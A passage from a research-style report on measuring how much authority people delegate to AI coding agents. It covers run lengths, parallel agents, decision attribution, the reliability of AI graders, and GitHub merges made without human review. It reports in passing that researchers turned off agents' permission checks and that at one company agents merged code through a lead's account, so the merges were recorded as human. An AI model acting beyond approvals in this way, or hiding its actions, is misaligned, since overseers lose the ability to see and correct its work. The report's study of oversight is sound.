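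The second row is from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), and the third is from Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, so its median shows only that most turns are very short. Jellyfish also includes the time an agent spends waiting, which helps to explain the 94 minutes.

All three sources find that most turns are short and a few are very long, but not all find that the long ones keep getting longer. In the SWE-chat data, the length of the longest turns fluctuated over nine months without a clear trend. The dataset leaves out sessions whose output the user abandoned completely, which could include long runs that went wrong.

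### Who ends the turn

A turn can end early because the agent stops to ask something or because the user interrupts. Anthropic found that Claude asks more often than users interrupt, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of Claude's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to seek approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic concludes that Claude limits its own autonomy when it is unsure, but adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

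Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing. Users also corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported that it had failed, after roughly 46% of prompts. The researchers infer that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance.

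Part of the disagreement could come from how the two studies classify stops. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interruptions came just after the agent presented a finished plan for approval. A user who rejects the plan is answering the agent, but the log records the rejection as an interruption. If these cases counted as stops by the agent, both rates would be roughly 3.8% of turns. The tasks also matter, because agents in SWE-chat asked questions in 6.8% of turns when writing code but in 2.7% when explaining or testing it. Neither study shows whether agents ask when they should, since that requires knowing which unasked questions would have prevented a mistake.

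### Agent hours and parallel agents

Turn length is a poor measure for people who run many agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, added up how long OpenAI's Codex worked for each user per day. On 11 June 2026, the median among OpenAI employees who used it was 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. That total had grown by nearly 88% since 7 April. Totals outside OpenAI were substantially lower, but the 99th percentile also rose, by about 25% for users on organisations' accounts and 50% for those on personal ones.

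These totals depend on several rules:

- The researchers counted the time Codex took to respond, plus any gap of up to 30 minutes between responses. They dropped longer gaps, which often meant that the agent was paused or waiting for the user.
- They added overlapping turns together and assigned each turn to the day it began, even if it ran past midnight.
- They left out turns that weren't interactive, such as those launched by a batch script.

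Suppose an agent writes code for 10 minutes, waits 25 minutes for a test to finish, and then waits 40 minutes for its user to answer a question. Its runtime under the rules is 35 minutes, which excludes the wait for the user. If the user had answered after 20 minutes, that wait could have counted too, bringing the runtime to 55 minutes. Switching on auto-approve can therefore reduce measured runtime while increasing the agent's authority, because the agent no longer waits for approval. Leaving out scripted runs also removes some of the work most likely to be unattended.

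A total of 71 hours could come from three agents running day and night, or from 71 one-hour tasks with a person checking each result. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) confirms that the heaviest users spread their hours over several parallel agents, but does not report how long each agent ran between human messages.

Running many agents at once was common only inside OpenAI. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of OpenAI employees who used Codex ran five or more agents at once, and 10.7% never ran more than one. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran more than one, and most of the rest never ran more than two. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI isn't typical, because its staff have unlimited use, training and colleagues who build the product.

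Peak figures also overstate how much people run several agents at once, because an overlap of just over 30 seconds is enough to count. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that over 30 days, 84% of Claude Code users peaked at one or two agents and 4.7% reached four or more, but several agents were running in only 6.1% of active time. Even users who had reached four spent most of their time with one. Jellyfish suspects that people can't pay attention to more than one or two agents at a time, which would limit growth in concurrent use until agents need less attention.

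A time-weighted average avoids the problem with peaks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models' abilities, calculated one for seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports that six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 agents while at least one agent was active, and the seventh averaged 2.32. Counting the helper agents that these agents had started raised the seventh person's average to 2.74. Jellyfish couldn't detect helpers, which are common. In SWE-chat, Claude Code handed at least one task to a helper in 48% of sessions.

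### Why clock time misleads

A faster model does the same work in a shorter turn. *AgentTime* (2026) gave two coding agents the same set of programs to rebuild from scratch, in a sandbox with no internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code took 85 minutes on average and passed 65.1% of the tests, while GPT-5.5 in Codex took 17.5 minutes and passed 60.5%. If a company switched from the first to the second, its average run length would fall by about four-fifths, even though its staff delegated the same tasks with the same freedom. The same model can also run at different speeds. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produced output 2.5 times as quickly with Opus 4.6.

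Helper agents shorten turns too. If an agent splits an hour of work among four helpers that run side by side, the turn may last only 15 minutes.

Waiting has the opposite effect, making elapsed time longer than the time an agent spent working. Jellyfish Research looked at a small sample of the longest runs and found one that lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another agent woke up every ten minutes to check something and produced no output. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five research agents each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before finishing a draft, but usage limits added up to 6.3 hours of waiting in one of the runs.

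These research agents also show that it can be hard to tell where a turn ends. No person gave them advice or permission after the start, but a second agent sent them 19 messages in total, mostly to restart them after a usage limit. Software that treated each message as a person's would split one unattended run into several short turns. METR notes the same risk in its own data, because messages written by a model can look just like those a person typed.

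A longer run also doesn't necessarily mean that more work gets done. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), agents revised robot-control programs after feedback. DeepSeek V4 had the longest sessions but improved its success rate by only 6 percentage points, while GPT-6 Sol improved by 20 points in sessions of about three minutes. Jellyfish describes long-running agents as more productive because their turns led to about 20 times as many commits (saved code changes) as ordinary turns. But the long turns lasted at least 94 minutes, compared with a median of one minute, so they almost certainly produced fewer commits per minute.

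Jellyfish also reports that people were active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Much of this difference is due to turn length alone. A user who types for one minute is active for half of a two-minute turn but only 1% of a 100-minute turn, even if they supervise both in the same way.

Counting actions avoids the problems of speed and waiting, but it doesn't account for differences in the actions' importance. A study of run length would be more useful if it reported active time, actions and helper agents together, and followed the same users from month to month.

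### Time horizons and the deployment overhang

People often compare run length with METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Baumann and colleagues cite a METR estimate of 12 hours for Claude Code. That figure is probably out of date, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports fast progress as of November. An agent's running time can be much shorter than its time horizon. The programs in *AgentTime* could take people hours or days to rebuild, yet GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes on them. A task that takes a person 12 hours could therefore take an agent a single 55-minute turn.

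A 50% success rate is also a low bar for leaving an agent unattended. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% success because measuring it would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short. Someone deciding whether to let an agent run overnight would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

The difference between the two measures is therefore poor evidence for Anthropic's deployment overhang, the idea that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic also pointed to the smooth growth of the longest turns, but the Jellyfish data are less smooth. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.7, it spiked above 150 minutes soon after people began using the model, then settled near 90. The spike suggests that a new model can change behaviour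 quickly, although the early users may have been the most ambitious. Even smooth growth could result from more capable models, because people switch to a new model gradually.

Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This shows that people could step in less without getting worse results. But Anthropic released better models during those months, so its staff may have stepped in less because the models had improved, rather than because they were making more use of abilities the models already had.

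A fairer comparison would measure both sides in human working time. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long a person would need for the tasks that users gave Codex. In May 2026, 25.6% of sampled personal-account users made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours, up from 2.1% in December. Most users made no such request that month, even though the best models could complete many tasks of that size. This supports some kind of overhang, but the rise since December suggests that it was shrinking quickly. The estimates are rough and come from a small sample of people who let OpenAI train on their data.

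Even this comparison can't separate unwillingness to delegate from a lack of large tasks. Someone may give an agent only five-minute fixes because their work consists of five-minute fixes. An experiment could separate the two by giving people the same model and large tasks, and randomly varying how long the agent works before it has to check in. If the results were just as good with fewer check-ins, people who now insist on frequent ones would be giving the agent less autonomy than it can handle.

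## Which decisions do people keep, and which pass to the agent?

Run length measures how long an agent works between messages, but not what it decides in that time. An agent might spend an hour carrying out detailed instructions, or a minute choosing which customers get a refund. Some researchers therefore measure delegation by examining transcripts of the work. They usually have an AI model judge who decided what, because hundreds of thousands of transcripts are too many for people to read. By this measure, people who use Claude Code make most of the decisions about what to do and leave most decisions about how to do it to the agent.

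### How decision attribution works

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) introduced a method called *decision attribution*. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model reads each session and goes through these steps:

1. It lists the meaningful decisions.
2. It sorts them into two types. Planning decisions settle the goal, the approach and when the work is finished, while execution decisions settle details such as the code itself, the files to edit and the commands to run.
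3. It attributes each decision to the user or to Claude.

The result for each session is the percentage of planning decisions that the user made, and the same percentage for execution. Suppose an accountant asks Claude Code for a program that matches bank payments to invoices. The model might produce this list:

| Decision | Type | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Match payments to invoices by amount and date | Planning | User |
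| Accept dates up to two days apart | Planning | User |
| List unmatched payments for a person to check | Planning | Claude |
| Stop when the March totals agree with the ledger | Planning | User |
| Write the program in Python | Execution | Claude |
| Reuse an existing file reader | Execution | Claude |
| Save the results as a spreadsheet | Execution | User |
| Keep the payments in a temporary database | Execution | Claude |
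| Run the program on last year's statements first | Execution | Claude |

The accountant made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%). Anthropic's averages across real sessions were about 70% and 20%.

These shares depend on what the model counts as a meaningful decision. If it had also listed 15 small coding choices by Claude, the accountant's execution share would have fallen to 5%, even though the work was done in the same way. Both shares also give every decision equal weight, although the consequences of an execution decision can be serious. For example, choosing which command to run is an execution decision even if the command deletes a live database.

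Decision attribution shows who came up with each choice, but identifying who could have stopped it requires the permission settings. If the accountant had approved every command by hand, the delegation share by actions would be zero, but Claude would still have made 80% of the execution decisions.

Data from agent sessions leave out the tasks that people never give to an agent. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 51% said they do so when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. They make every decision in those tasks themselves, so an average over agent sessions understates how much people decide across all their work.

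### Proposing and choosing

If Claude suggested listing the unmatched payments separately and the accountant replied "fine", it isn't obvious who made the decision. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by the developers of an AI model of that name, avoids this problem by recording who proposed an option separately from who selected it. The data come from 769 task records by 56 people who worked on the model with AI agents.

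According to these records, people made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope, 85.5% of those about methods or parameters, and 81.9% of those about what counted as acceptable work. But in 55.4% of the decisions about methods, they chose an option that AI had proposed. People's share of these decisions is therefore 85.5% if all their final choices count, but about 30% if only choices of their own proposals count. The same ambiguity could affect Anthropic's 70% figure.

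The Atria records are participants' own accounts, and people may overstate their part in a decision. The records are still a useful check on Anthropic's result, because a different organisation collected them by a different method and also found that people mostly kept decisions about goals.

For 22 of the Atria participants, each prompt led to a median of 11.0 agent actions at the start of a four-week period in August and September 2026, and 28.5 by the end. The developers argue that this rise doesn't show growing autonomy, because people still made the decisions and each decision set off more work. But they also write that each decision now depends on more agent work than one person can inspect closely, and they worry that people could become reviewers who can only say "yes". This weakens their argument, because a researcher who picks a method based on experiments that an agent designed,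 ran and summarised has made the final choice but has little independent basis for it.

Many of these researchers also turned off their agents' permission checks so that long runs wouldn't stall. The developers concede that convenience set the limits of the agents' authority in practice, "rather than any deliberate allocation of authority".

### Skilled delegation or loss of control?

In Anthropic's sessions, each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100. Actions per prompt rose with the user's expertise. A prompt in a typical novice session led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session.

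Expertise here means knowledge of the task. Claude rated it on a five-point scale based on how precisely users framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules the program must enforce would count as an expert.

Experts may delegate more because they do it well. A precise instruction gives the agent enough to keep working for longer, and session success rates support this reading. Anthropic counts a session as a *verified success* if Claude judges that users got what they wanted and there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, expert sessions still ended in verified success 15% of the time,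 against 4% for novices.

Long chains of actions could also mean that people have stopped deciding, and some of Anthropic's figures fit this reading too. Each prompt set off about 16 actions, the most of any group, where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions. A long chain can therefore follow a precise instruction from an expert or a vague one from somebody who has left the planning to Claude, and counting actions per prompt isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Comparing experts' and novices' shares of the planning decisions on the same tasks would be a better test.

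The gap between 5 actions for novices and 12 for experts, a 140% increase, also exaggerates the effect of expertise. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert. Claude also rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a well-written instruction could have raised both ratings, although the requirement for hard evidence limits this problem.

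The tasks people choose to hand over are separate evidence that they delegate skillfully. In interviews, engineers at Anthropic said they tend to delegate tasks that are boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and many kept most design decisions for themselves. Most staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

The volume of work agents do is harder to reconcile with close control. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees can stay in control without reading everything, but someone has to decide what to skip, and staff now spend time building tools to monitor their agents.

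Keeping the planning decisions is also worth less if the agent doesn't follow the plan. *Waypoint* (2026), which studies how people plan work with coding agents, cautions that a plan doesn't guarantee faithful execution. The accountant's decision to accept dates up to two days apart has no effect if the program accepts dates up to five days apart, yet a transcript might still record that decision as the user's. A stricter measure would be the fraction of the user's decisions that the finished work follows.

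On balance, the evidence suggests that people delegate skillfully in the typical expert session, where they know the task and get better results. There is much less evidence about sessions with hundreds of actions per prompt, where checking is hardest.

### Agents built on the API

Claude Code is a single product, used mostly for programming. Anthropic's February 2026 study also sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API, the interface that connects other companies' software to its models. The study estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of these calls, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

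Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic suggests this is partly because complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give the agent more independence.

Anthropic calls these estimates of human involvement upper bounds because Claude's mistakes mostly inflated them. Manual checks nearly always agreed when Claude found no human involvement, but Claude sometimes counted a person as involved because their words appeared in the transcript, even though they weren't steering the agent. For example, an agent that moderates a forum reads comments by people who don't know it exists. If one in ten of the calls that Claude counted as having a human involved had none, the true share would be about 66% instead of 73%. Anthropic also treats the 80% as an upper bound on the share with direct human oversight.

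But these are upper bounds only on the human involvement that was visible to Claude. If an insurer's agent drafts refunds through the API and a clerk then approves each one in the insurer's own software, the clerk's involvement would not be visible to Claude. The true share of actions under human oversight could therefore be lower or higher than 73%.

Irreversible actions can make up only 0.8% of an agent's actions and still occur in every job, because most actions only prepare for others. For example, an agent that reads 124 files and then emails a customer takes one irreversible action in 125. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls. How much those calls matter depends on whether a person was involved in them, which the overall averages can't show.

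Anthropic also averaged Claude's ratings of risk and autonomy, both out of 10, over groups of similar actions. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and some of those looked like security tests. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. It left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use by a handful of firms wouldn't appear.

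### The directive share

The longest-running series of this kind is the Anthropic Economic Index, which has tracked how people use Claude's chat service, Claude.ai, since early 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's five types of conversation. In a directive conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user also hands over the task but gives feedback as needed. These two types are called automation. The other three, called augmentation, are learning, working on a task together, and asking Claude to check the user's own work.

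| Date of conversations | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

Appel and colleagues interpreted the rise to 39% as a sign that users were trusting Claude with more autonomy, perhaps because the models had improved or people had learned to delegate. Three months later, more than half of the rise had disappeared. Anthropic (2026) suggested in *Economic primitives* that new features such as file creation and memory had encouraged collaboration. It still saw an underlying trend towards automation, but three data points are weak evidence for one.

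The automation share also depends on which model classifies the conversations. When Appel and colleagues had an older Claude model classify the August conversations, the share was 45% instead of 49%, a difference as large as the drop from August to November. The directive share rose strongly with either model, so the increase during 2025 was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again in February 2026, according to *Learning curves*, the next edition from Anthropic (2026). However, a separate rating in the same edition showed that users were giving Claude slightly more autonomy. People had also been moving coding work from Claude.ai to products that use the API, including Claude Code, which can lower the directive share on Claude.ai even if nobody delegates less. For example, if 40 of 100 chats are directive and 20 of those are coding tasks that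 move to Claude Code, the directive share on Claude.ai falls from 40% to 25% (20 of 80).

*Learning curves* also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to use Claude.ai directively, but in Claude Code, experienced users auto-approve more. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since someone can go back and forth with Claude over what to build and then let it work without approvals. The two groups of users also differ, and neither comparison follows the same people over time.

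A bigger problem is that a directive conversation may delegate very little authority. "Translate this document" is directive, but the document largely determines the answer. A conversation classed as augmentation can also delegate a lot. In a study of 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If the user simply adopts Claude's answer, Claude has in effect made an important judgement, but the index could well class the conversation as learning, which is a type of augmentation.

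In the June 2026 edition, *Cadences*, which was still the latest in mid-November, Anthropic had Claude rate how much freedom it had to make decisions, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations scored low, while apps, games and presentations scored high. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The average gap was 0.37 points, about two-thirds of which arose because people delegated more on the same tasks. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained when the comparison was limited to Claude Sonnet models, so the choice of product seems to matter more than the choice of model.

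The directive share on Claude.ai is a poor guide to delegation overall, because it could fall year after year while people moved their most delegated work to agents.

### How far to trust an AI grader

Claude rated its own autonomy in all of Anthropic's figures. It might credit a user with its own idea, or the other way round. Manual checks on API calls found that it tended to overestimate human involvement. If it does the same when it attributes decisions, people's true share of planning decisions is below 70%. Anthropic compared some classifications with automatic records and found that more than 90% of the sessions Claude labelled as writing or changing code had in fact changed code. That check confirms the kind of work but doesn't show who made the decisions. Anthropic also found that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, though two models can share a bias. The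 sessions may also be too long and complex for human raters to label reliably.

The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams put their own questions to Claude about samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each. A Stanford University team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of conversations and set the direction in nearly three-quarters. These groups must overlap, so people often set the direction even when they delegated a consequential task.

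None of the teams could read the conversations, which made errors hard to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even when it has little evidence. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from an Oxford University team because it strongly suspected that the question's poor wording had made them misleading. Decision attribution could have a similar problem whenever a decision emerged from discussion and the grader has to credit either the person or the agent.

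*Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) applies a similar approach to SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions that open-source developers chose to publish. A model reads the user's prompts and looks for signs of control, such as correcting the agent or planning before delegating, and for signs of passivity, such as vague one-line requests. Because the sessions are public, anyone can check the model's ratings against them. But people who publish their sessions may not be typical users, and prompts alone can't show decisions the agent made without telling the user.

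Decision attribution also leaves out the sessions in which people are least likely to be present. Anthropic excluded single-prompt runs with no follow-up and runs started by other software, and says this non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. If it made up 40% of sessions, and people made 10% of the planning decisions in those, people's share of planning decisions across all sessions would be 46%, not 70%.

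Finally, a transcript ends before the work takes effect, so Anthropic can't see whether people later use the code or throw it away. If a colleague rejects the accountant's program the next day, none of Claude's decisions will have mattered, but the session will still count in the averages.

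## How much AI-written code is merged without human review?

A coding agent's work takes effect when somebody merges it, and on public GitHub projects anyone can see who reviewed and merged a pull request. In 2025, about four in five merged pull requests that people had opened with an agent's help received no comment or review from another person, compared with about one in five where researchers detected no agent. Much of that gap probably reflects which projects use agents and who the researchers counted as the author. Nearly all the merges came from people's accounts.

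### Four different rates

Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests in a month. AI wrote some of the code in 70 of them, and agents prepared 40 of those 70 from start to finish. GitHub has no record of a review for 25 of the 40, and a script merged one of those 25 without anybody looking at it. The team could report that AI wrote code in 70% of its pull requests, or that agents prepared 40% of them. It could also report that 62.5% of the agents' pull requests were merged with no recorded review, or that 2.5% were merged with no human involved.

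Figures on how much code AI writes are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of how much authority it has. In DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), developers at over 400 companies estimated that 51.9% of their code in the second quarter of 2026 was written by AI without major human rewrites. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, treats these answers as estimates of how much coding work people hand to AI, but the answers don't show whether anybody read the code before merging it.

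### How researchers detect an agent's work

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) explains that GitHub Copilot, Devin and Google Jules open pull requests from their own accounts. Claude Code and Codex, and usually Cursor, work through the developer's account. These agents may be named in the branch name, such as "codex/fix-login" (a branch is the separate copy of the code that holds the change), or in a line of the commit message that lists them as co-author. Researchers have to find their pull requests by these two signs, and a developer can change or delete both.

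The number of pull requests attributed to agents depends on how much evidence researchers require. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) started with 4.56 million pull requests that seemed to come from agents and excluded 38% of them, nearly always because a branch name was the only evidence. A study that accepted branch names would have counted about 60% more agent pull requests in the same data.

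When researchers fail to identify an agent, its pull requests usually end up in the human comparison group. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) checked 6,618 supposedly human pull requests from a widely used dataset and removed 1,044 (16%) as the work of agents or other bots.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compared GitHub's records with the saved transcripts of coding agents at Bashi AI, a London start-up. It linked 657 merged pull requests to agents, but only 229 carried an explicit marker. It inferred the rest from the account that opened them, and the transcripts confirmed 330 of the 342 that could be checked. These results come from one company where a single person ran many agents, so they can't be used to estimate how much the large studies miss. But when undetected agents' pull requests are counted as human, the human group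 looks more like the agent group, which tends to hide real differences between the two.

### What counts as a review

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and opens the pull request from their own account. CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, comments that a test is missing. The developer adds the test, replies "done" and merges. Whether this pull request counts as reviewed depends on the rule:

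| What the researchers count as a review | Reviewed? |
|---|---|
| Any review comment, including one from an AI system | Yes |
| Any human comment, including the author's | Yes |
| A comment or review from a person other than the author | No |
| A formal approval from a person other than the author | No |

If Copilot had opened the same pull request from its own account, the developer would not be its author, so their reply "done" would count as a comment from another person. The same work can therefore count as reviewed or unreviewed depending on which product the developer uses.

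### Unreviewed merges in the AIDev data

Many of the published rates come from AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. Researchers mostly use a subset with fuller records. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes this subset as 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Codex accounts for 65% of these pull requests and Claude Code for only 1.4%. Chung and Hassan (2026) report in *Collaborator or Assistant?* that more than 90% date from April to September 2025. AIDev therefore mainly records how early adopters handled Codex's pull requests in mid-2025.

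In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) added 174,567 pull requests that people had opened in the same projects over the same periods, with no agent detected. They counted how many pull requests received no feedback except from bots or the person who opened them. They also checked whether that person "owned" any code, meaning they had written lines that were still in the project just before its first agent-assisted pull request.

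| Who opened the pull request | Merged | No feedback from another person |
|---|---|---|
| Person using an agent, owned no code | 13,618 | 86.8% |
| Person using an agent, owned code | 5,645 | 60.3% |
| Person with no detected agent, owned no code | 80,396 | 23.0% |
| Person with no detected agent, owned code | 59,646 | 15.4% |
| Agent's own account | 4,751 | 1.7% |

The paper's abstract gives "approximately 80%" for people who used an agent and owned no code, but the counts in the paper work out to 87% for that group and 79% for everyone who used an agent. The comparable figure for everyone without a detected agent is 19.8%.

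Many of the people counted as owning no code were probably not strangers to the projects that merged their AI-written code without a recorded review. Someone who joined a team after its first agent-assisted pull request counts as owning no code, and so may someone whose name in the code's history differs from their GitHub name, since Gao and colleagues didn't match aliases. Only people with write access can merge on GitHub, and these pull requests were merged after about four hours on average, which fits team members merging their own agents' work. But a maintainer who read a stranger's change and merged it without comment would leave the same record.

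The difference between 79% and the 1.7% for agents' own accounts partly reflects where people talk to their agents, so it doesn't mean that people distrust Copilot and trust Codex. Someone who wants Copilot to change its work can comment on the pull request, and GitHub records the comment as coming from another person. Someone using Codex can ask for the same change inside Codex before the pull request exists.

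### The human baseline

Programmers merged their own work long before they had agents. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that submitters merged their own work in 57.6% of the merged human pull requests in the AIDev data, compared with 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests. The true human figure is uncertain because Duma and colleagues later found many bots in this human group.

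Some projects treat agents' work more strictly than people's. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared fixes for slow code in five projects, where nearly all the agent pull requests came from Devin. Among pull requests that no third party had approved, the projects merged 61% of those from humans, usually by the people who wrote them, and 12% of those from agents. In Airbyte, one of the five, third parties approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, but 152 were merged.

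Duma and colleagues found that the share of agent pull requests left unreviewed depends greatly on which projects are included. Across the AIDev subset, 61.4% of agent pull requests had no review of any kind. In projects that also had human pull requests in the data, 28.9% of agent pull requests and 34.5% of human ones had no review. Many of the reviews came only from AI systems, but human reviewers took part in similar shares of agents' pull requests (30.1%) and people's (30.8%). These figures include unmerged pull requests.

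Gao and colleagues also compared pull requests from a shared set of projects but found a large gap. One likely reason is that they pooled the pull requests from all projects. Suppose a lone developer merges 900 agent pull requests and 100 of their own without review, while a large team merges 100 agent pull requests and 900 human ones and reviews them all. Neither project treats agents differently from people, but in the combined data 90% of agent pull requests are unreviewed and only 10% of human ones.

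Averaging the rates of individual projects avoids this problem. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, did so for a sample of 2,860 projects that had merged work from both agents and people:

| Humans who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
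| At least one other person | 25.4% | 48.0% |

Here, the author of an agent's pull request is the developer who launched the agent. By that definition, 75% of agents' changes had no second person on record, compared with 52% of human changes. If the agent counts as the author, the developer becomes an independent reviewer, and only 34.5% of agents' changes lacked one, a lower share than for human changes. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible.

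When measuring decision authority, it makes sense to count the developer as a possible reviewer, because a developer who reads an agent's change and merges it has made the decision. Review by a second person matters more for measuring whether the usual safeguards still apply, and agent pull requests get it about half as often as human ones. But about half of human changes also have no second reviewer on record, so an unreviewed agent merge is not always a departure from earlier practice.

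### What the reviewers did

When people review an agent's work, usually only one person does so. Raida (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, analysed 25,264 AIDev pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single person both reviewed the change and contributed code to it, and in another 9.8% a single person only reviewed it. The pattern was strongest in projects with five or fewer contributors. Raida adds in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* that even the busiest small projects mostly kept to one reviewer.

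These figures seem to contradict Duma and colleagues, who found no review for most pull requests in the same dataset. Raida identified the people involved partly by who had committed to, merged or closed each pull request, so some of the "reviewers" may have done nothing on GitHub except merge. For agents that work through a developer's account, the one person involved may also be the developer who launched the agent. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that this person reviewed the code, though it is good evidence that second reviewers were rare.

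Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked for signs that reviewers had changed the result. They read 364 merged pull requests from a set of 9,799 closed agent pull requests that they call human-reviewed, meaning at least one person had commented. The agent revised its work after feedback in 7.7% of the 364, and a reviewer edited the code directly in another 7.7%. They found neither in 79.1%, and the rest were unclear.

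Reviewers visibly shaped 29 of the 49 Copilot pull requests but only 1 of the 167 from Codex. Codex users may have made their corrections before opening a pull request. A change that needed no correction would also show no reviewer influence. Without a human comparison group, the study can't show whether 79.1% is high.

### Merges with no human at all

Chung and Hassan looked for merges in which no person took part. They reconstructed the histories of 29,585 AIDev pull requests and found that automated accounts had carried out 54 of the merges (0.24%). A person had already reviewed the change in 33 of these cases. The other 21, or 0.07% of all pull requests studied, had no recorded review before the merge. Some of those may still reflect a human decision, for example if a maintainer had told GitHub to merge the change as soon as its tests passed.

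If a person's merge counts as approval, the delegation share, measured by code changes, was close to zero in this dataset, even though most Codex pull requests had no recorded review. Both can be true because a person can merge code with one click, without reading it.

Chung and Hassan call the 0.07% an upper bound, but that holds only if a person made every merge credited to a human account. At Bashi AI, agents worked through the technical lead's account and issued most of the merges that GitHub attributed to the lead. Chung and Hassan's method would have counted all of those agent merges as human. Perhaps few developers worked that way in mid-2025, but nobody has measured how many do now.

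### Is human review becoming rarer?

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. These are shares of all pull requests in the sample, so large projects count for more than in the averages above. Comments by the pull request's own author also count as a review, and reviews by a second person became only modestly more common.

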